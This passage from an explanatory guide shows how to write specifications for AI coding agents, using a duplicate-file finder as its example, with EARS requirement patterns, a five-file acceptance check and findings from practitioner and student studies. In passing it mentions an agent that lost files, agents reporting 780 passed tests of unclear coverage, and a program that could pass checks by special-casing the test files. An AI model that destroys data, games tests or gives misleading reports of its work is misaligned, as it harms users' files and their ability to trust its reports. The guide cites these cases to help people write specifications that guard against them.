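| During a state | While…, the system shall… | While in flight, keep fuel flow above a minimum | While comparing files, stay below a memory limit |
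| After something unwanted | If…, then the system shall… | If the airspeed data is faulty, use an estimate | If a file is unreadable, skip it |
| With an optional feature | Where…, the system shall… | Where there is overspeed protection, test it before departure | None, as the tool has no optional features |

The patterns can also be combined. For example, when an aircraft is on the ground, a command for reverse thrust has to activate the equipment that slows the aircraft, but in flight the control system has to block the same command. A requirement that left out "while the aircraft is on the ground" could be catastrophic.

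Unwanted events have their own pattern because, in the experience of Mavin and colleagues, early requirements often omit them. For the duplicate finder, most of these concern files or folders the tool can't handle normally:

- **R11.** If the review folder already has a file at the new path, then the tool MUST skip the duplicate.
- **R12.** If the tool cannot read a file, then it MUST skip that file.
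- **R13.** If the tool cannot create a folder it needs, then it MUST skip each file that belongs there.
- **R14.** If the two folders are the same or one is inside the other, then the tool MUST stop.
- **R15.** If the two folders are on different drives, then the tool MUST stop.
- **R16.** The tool MUST ignore each empty file.
- **R17.** The tool MUST ignore each file whose name, or whose folder's name, starts with a dot.
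- **R18.** The tool MUST ignore each symbolic link, which is a file that only points to another one.
- **R19.** While it compares files, the tool MUST use less than 200 MB of memory, for files of up to 10 GB.

R13 covers the situation in which the Gemini agent lost files. R15 is there because moving a file to another drive means copying it and then deleting the original, which is riskier than changing its location on the same drive. This means the owner can't put the review folder on a memory stick.

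R19 states a measurable limit and the conditions under which it applies. Without this requirement, an agent might write a program that loads each whole file into memory, which works for documents but fails for long videos. A requirement like "The tool should be memory-efficient" would give neither the agent nor the owner anything to test. An EPIC project similarly required results within five seconds on networks of up to 500 devices.

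The evidence for EARS is modest. Mavin and colleagues used it to rewrite 36 requirements from an engine regulation as 47, and the average length fell from 36.9 to 25.6 words. Five of the eight kinds of problem they counted disappeared, including untestable requirements, and the others became less common. But the team included the company's expert on the regulation, and nobody rewrote the same text without EARS for comparison. The researchers also warn that other requirements may still have been missing. The intended readers were engineers, so the study doesn't show that language models follow EARS sentences more reliably than ordinary ones.

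### The plan and an open question

The requirements so far describe what the owner can observe. Decisions about how to build the tool go into a separate plan:

- Use Python 3.12 or later.
- Use only Python's standard library, because the owner can't install packages on this computer.
- Put the program in one file, `dupes.py`.

ISO/IEC/IEEE defines a constraint as a limitation imposed from outside. The ban on extra packages fits this definition, but a preference for one method of comparing files would not. INCOSE advises leaving out implementation unless there is a reason to restrict it. The plan therefore doesn't mention hashing, a common way to compare files by calculating a short code from each one. The agent may use it or not, as long as the tool finds the right duplicates. The plan also sets no rules about classes or layers, because structural constraints can make code less correct and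 this program needs hardly any.

Keeping behaviour separate from the plan makes it easier to see which statements the owner cares about. But an agent still needs technical context, and 14 of the 15 practitioners endorsed providing it. One practitioner's team had specified only a database, and the agents copied its structure into the rest of the program because they had no other model to follow.

One decision is still missing, so the specification marks it:

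- **[NEEDS CLARIFICATION]** Some files have two names but are stored only once (hard links). Are these duplicates?

Deleting one of a file's hard links frees no space while another remains. An owner who has never heard of hard links can't be expected to ask how the program should handle them, but an agent may raise the question if asked to list its open questions before it writes code. Marking a decision as open is an instruction to the agent not to make it alone. Nine practitioners strongly agreed with marking open decisions, and one pointed out that an agent may otherwise "just assume something".

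### A check with five files

The owner can check the main rules with a folder of five small text files. The table shows what should happen to each file after one run and which mistake that file could reveal.

| File | Content | Expected result | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a.txt` | `sun` | Stays | The wrong copy stays |
| `b.txt` | `sun` | Moves to `b.txt` in the review folder | The tool compares names instead of content |
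| `old/a.txt` | `sun` | Moves to `old/a.txt` in the review folder | The tool drops the subfolder |
| `old/b.txt` | `fun` | Stays | The tool compares only names or sizes |
| `.c.txt` | `sun` | Stays | The tool does not ignore hidden files |

The tool should print:

```
moved b.txt
moved old/a.txt
2 moved, 0 skipped
```

Before the run, the search folder has four copies of `sun` and one of `fun`. Afterwards, each folder should have two copies of `sun`, and `fun` should still be where it was, so R8 holds.

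Two more runs test repeated use. If the owner runs the same command again, nothing should move. If the owner then copies `a.txt` to `b.txt` and runs the tool once more, it should print `skipped b.txt`, because the review folder already has a file at that path. A tool that overwrites files would report a successful move, but the two folders would then have four copies of `sun` instead of five.

The agent can run these checks while it works. An example like this also helps if the agent misreads a rule or one of the rules misleads it. But a program could pass by treating these five files as a special case, so the owner should keep a similar folder with other names and contents for a final test. The unreadable file, the memory limit and the separate drives need their own tests.

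Practitioners in the EPIC study gave two reasons for wanting such checks. One said an agent can't stop at a sensible point without a definition of done. Another had seen agents report that 780 tests had passed when it wasn't clear what those tests covered. Someone who can't program can still check a result by opening two folders and counting five files.

### Specification scores and bug fixes

Claudino and colleagues also compared the projects' specification scores with their development history and code. These are the medians for each third of the projects:

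| | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification score, out of 30 | 18 or less | 19–22 | 23 or more |
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 20.4% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Commits (saved changes) | 439 | 917.5 | 942 |
| Contributors | 3 | 5.5 | 12.5 |
| Suspected bugs per 1,000 lines | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.235 |

The share of bug fixes is much lower in the top third than in the bottom third, but this doesn't show that better specifications prevented bugs. Projects in the top third had about four times as many contributors. A larger team may have more experienced programmers and more careful reviews, and may also write better specifications. The comparison did not adjust for project size, project age, or any other difference between the groups.

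The share of bug fixes also depends on how much other work a project does, so a team that adds many features has a lower share even if it fixes just as many bugs. Multiplying the medians gives roughly 90 bug fixes for the bottom third and 111 for the top third. A commit counted as a bug fix if its message began with a word such as "fix" or "hotfix", so teams that word their messages differently could get different results for the same work.

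An automated code checker found almost the same density of suspected bugs in the top and bottom thirds, and the small difference was not statistically significant. Across all projects, better specifications were weakly correlated with slightly fewer suspected bugs. The top third also had 15% less complexity per 1,000 lines of code. Clear boundaries might lead to simpler programs, but differences between the teams could also explain the lower complexity.

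Even the evidence for a difference in bug fixes is borderline. The reported p-value of 0.034 comes from a test for a difference in the expected direction only. Testing for a difference in either direction would have roughly doubled it to 0.07. Claudino and colleagues treat the results as ideas for further research. They could test whether specifications reduce bugs by giving agents the same tasks with and without a particular practice.

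### What the author has to know

Specifying the duplicate finder takes little technical vocabulary but a good deal of knowledge about files. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) supports this distinction with an analysis of 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. The students saw a few inputs and expected results for a function, then described the function in words. A model wrote code from the description, and the students could revise the description if the code failed.

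One task was to calculate a shopping bill with tax. A student correctly explained how to multiply the prices and quantities, add them up and apply the tax. For the first example, this gives 14.43 × 1.07 = 15.4401, but the expected answer was 15.44. The examples showed that the result should have at most two decimal places, but the student hadn't stated this rule. The program passed once the student added it.

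Experienced teachers listed the pieces of information, or clues, that each task required. A student's last prompt succeeded 86% of the time if it contained all the clues and 40% of the time if any were missing. Some prompts with missing clues succeeded only because they contained the answers to the tests.

Lucchetti and colleagues replaced technical terms in students' prompts and had two Llama 3.1 models write the programs again. Correcting unusual terms did not reliably improve the results, but some wrong terms made them worse. Examples were "set" for a list, because a set is a different type of data, and "print" for a function that should return its result.

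Students also tended to respond to failure by rewording. When their revisions led back to an earlier wrong result, they eventually succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 72% when they never entered such a loop. Most revisions in these loops added no new clue. Of the 44 attempts that escaped, 33 did so when the student added a clue or more detail to an existing one. If the duplicate finder moves the wrong copy, the owner should therefore check whether the rule is complete before rewording it.

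The models in this study are old, and current ones would probably have guessed the rounding rule more often. The teachers also compiled the clues partly from prompts that had succeeded, which makes the link between clues and success look stronger. Students who included every clue may simply have understood the task better, but a spec's author needs that understanding too.

Much of a specification concerns the domain, the part of the world the program deals with. Some programs check only whether a file exists, so even an empty file can be useful. A Python project, for example, can have many empty files named `__init__.py`. One EPIC practitioner noted that a billing system may need stricter accuracy than the part of a program that users see. A model's training may cover such rules in general but not which of them apply to the project.

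The author also has to know how things are likely to fail. People who work with the files, or with a similar program, often know this better than programmers do. They can say, for example, that the network drive disconnects every evening or that two colleagues use the same folder. It helps to go through each step of the tool and ask what happens if it fails. In the duplicate finder, asking this about "create the folder" leads to R13.

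Anyone specifying a change to an existing program needs to know what the code already does. If the program has its own function for moving files safely, the specification should name it so that the agent doesn't write another. Trying the instructions from the beginning also helps. Claudino and colleagues had an agent use EPIC to review one project's instructions. The agent found that the instructions required a file created only in a setup step, but never mentioned that step. An author who has already completed the setup can easily overlook such a gap.

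The author does not have to settle every choice. As with the photo app, the important ones are those where a wrong guess would do damage or be hard to correct. The owner can fix the format of the printed `moved` in a minute, but if the tool overwrites the only copy of a photo, no correction to the program will bring it back. A wrong guess about which copy stays falls between these two, because the owner can move the files back but may have thousands of them.

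Finally, the author needs a way to check that the result is correct without relying on the agent's report. If the author can't say what should happen to five small files, the specification is not ready.

### What to leave out, and when to skip the specification

A specification can leave out anything the agent can easily find in the project and any choice where every likely answer is acceptable. For the duplicate finder, that includes function names, the comparison method and the exact wording of error messages. General requests for "robust" or "user-friendly" software also add little, because they don't settle any specific choice. INCOSE warns against vague words such as "efficient" and "appropriate", and against escape clauses such as "where possible". For example, "Avoid overwriting files where possible" would still allow the tool to overwrite files, which it must not do.

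Each rule should appear in one place, since someone who changes one copy may forget the other. Examples are a useful exception because they repeat a rule in a different form, and a disagreement between the rule and the example can reveal a mistake.

The full specification has 19 requirements, and writing and checking them could take longer than sorting a few dozen files by hand. Someone who needs the tool once and has a backup could send a much shorter request:

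> Write a Python tool that finds files with identical content. Leave the copy with the shortest path in place and move the others to a review folder, keeping their subfolders. Never delete or overwrite a file.

This settles the choices most likely to cause damage or extra work. The owner can try the tool on a copy of the folder and add a rule if something goes wrong. Adding rules after failures would be a poor method for a tool that changes the only copy of someone's data, because the first failure could be irreversible.

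Several practitioners in the EPIC study had similar reservations. One saw little use for detailed planning early in a project, when people only want to get something running. Another doubted that anyone would read all the documents that agents produce. Claudino and colleagues suggest starting with the most widely endorsed practices and adding others as the project grows and omissions do more harm. If the owner later shares the duplicate finder with colleagues who have no backups, the rules for separate drives and unreadable files become worth adding.
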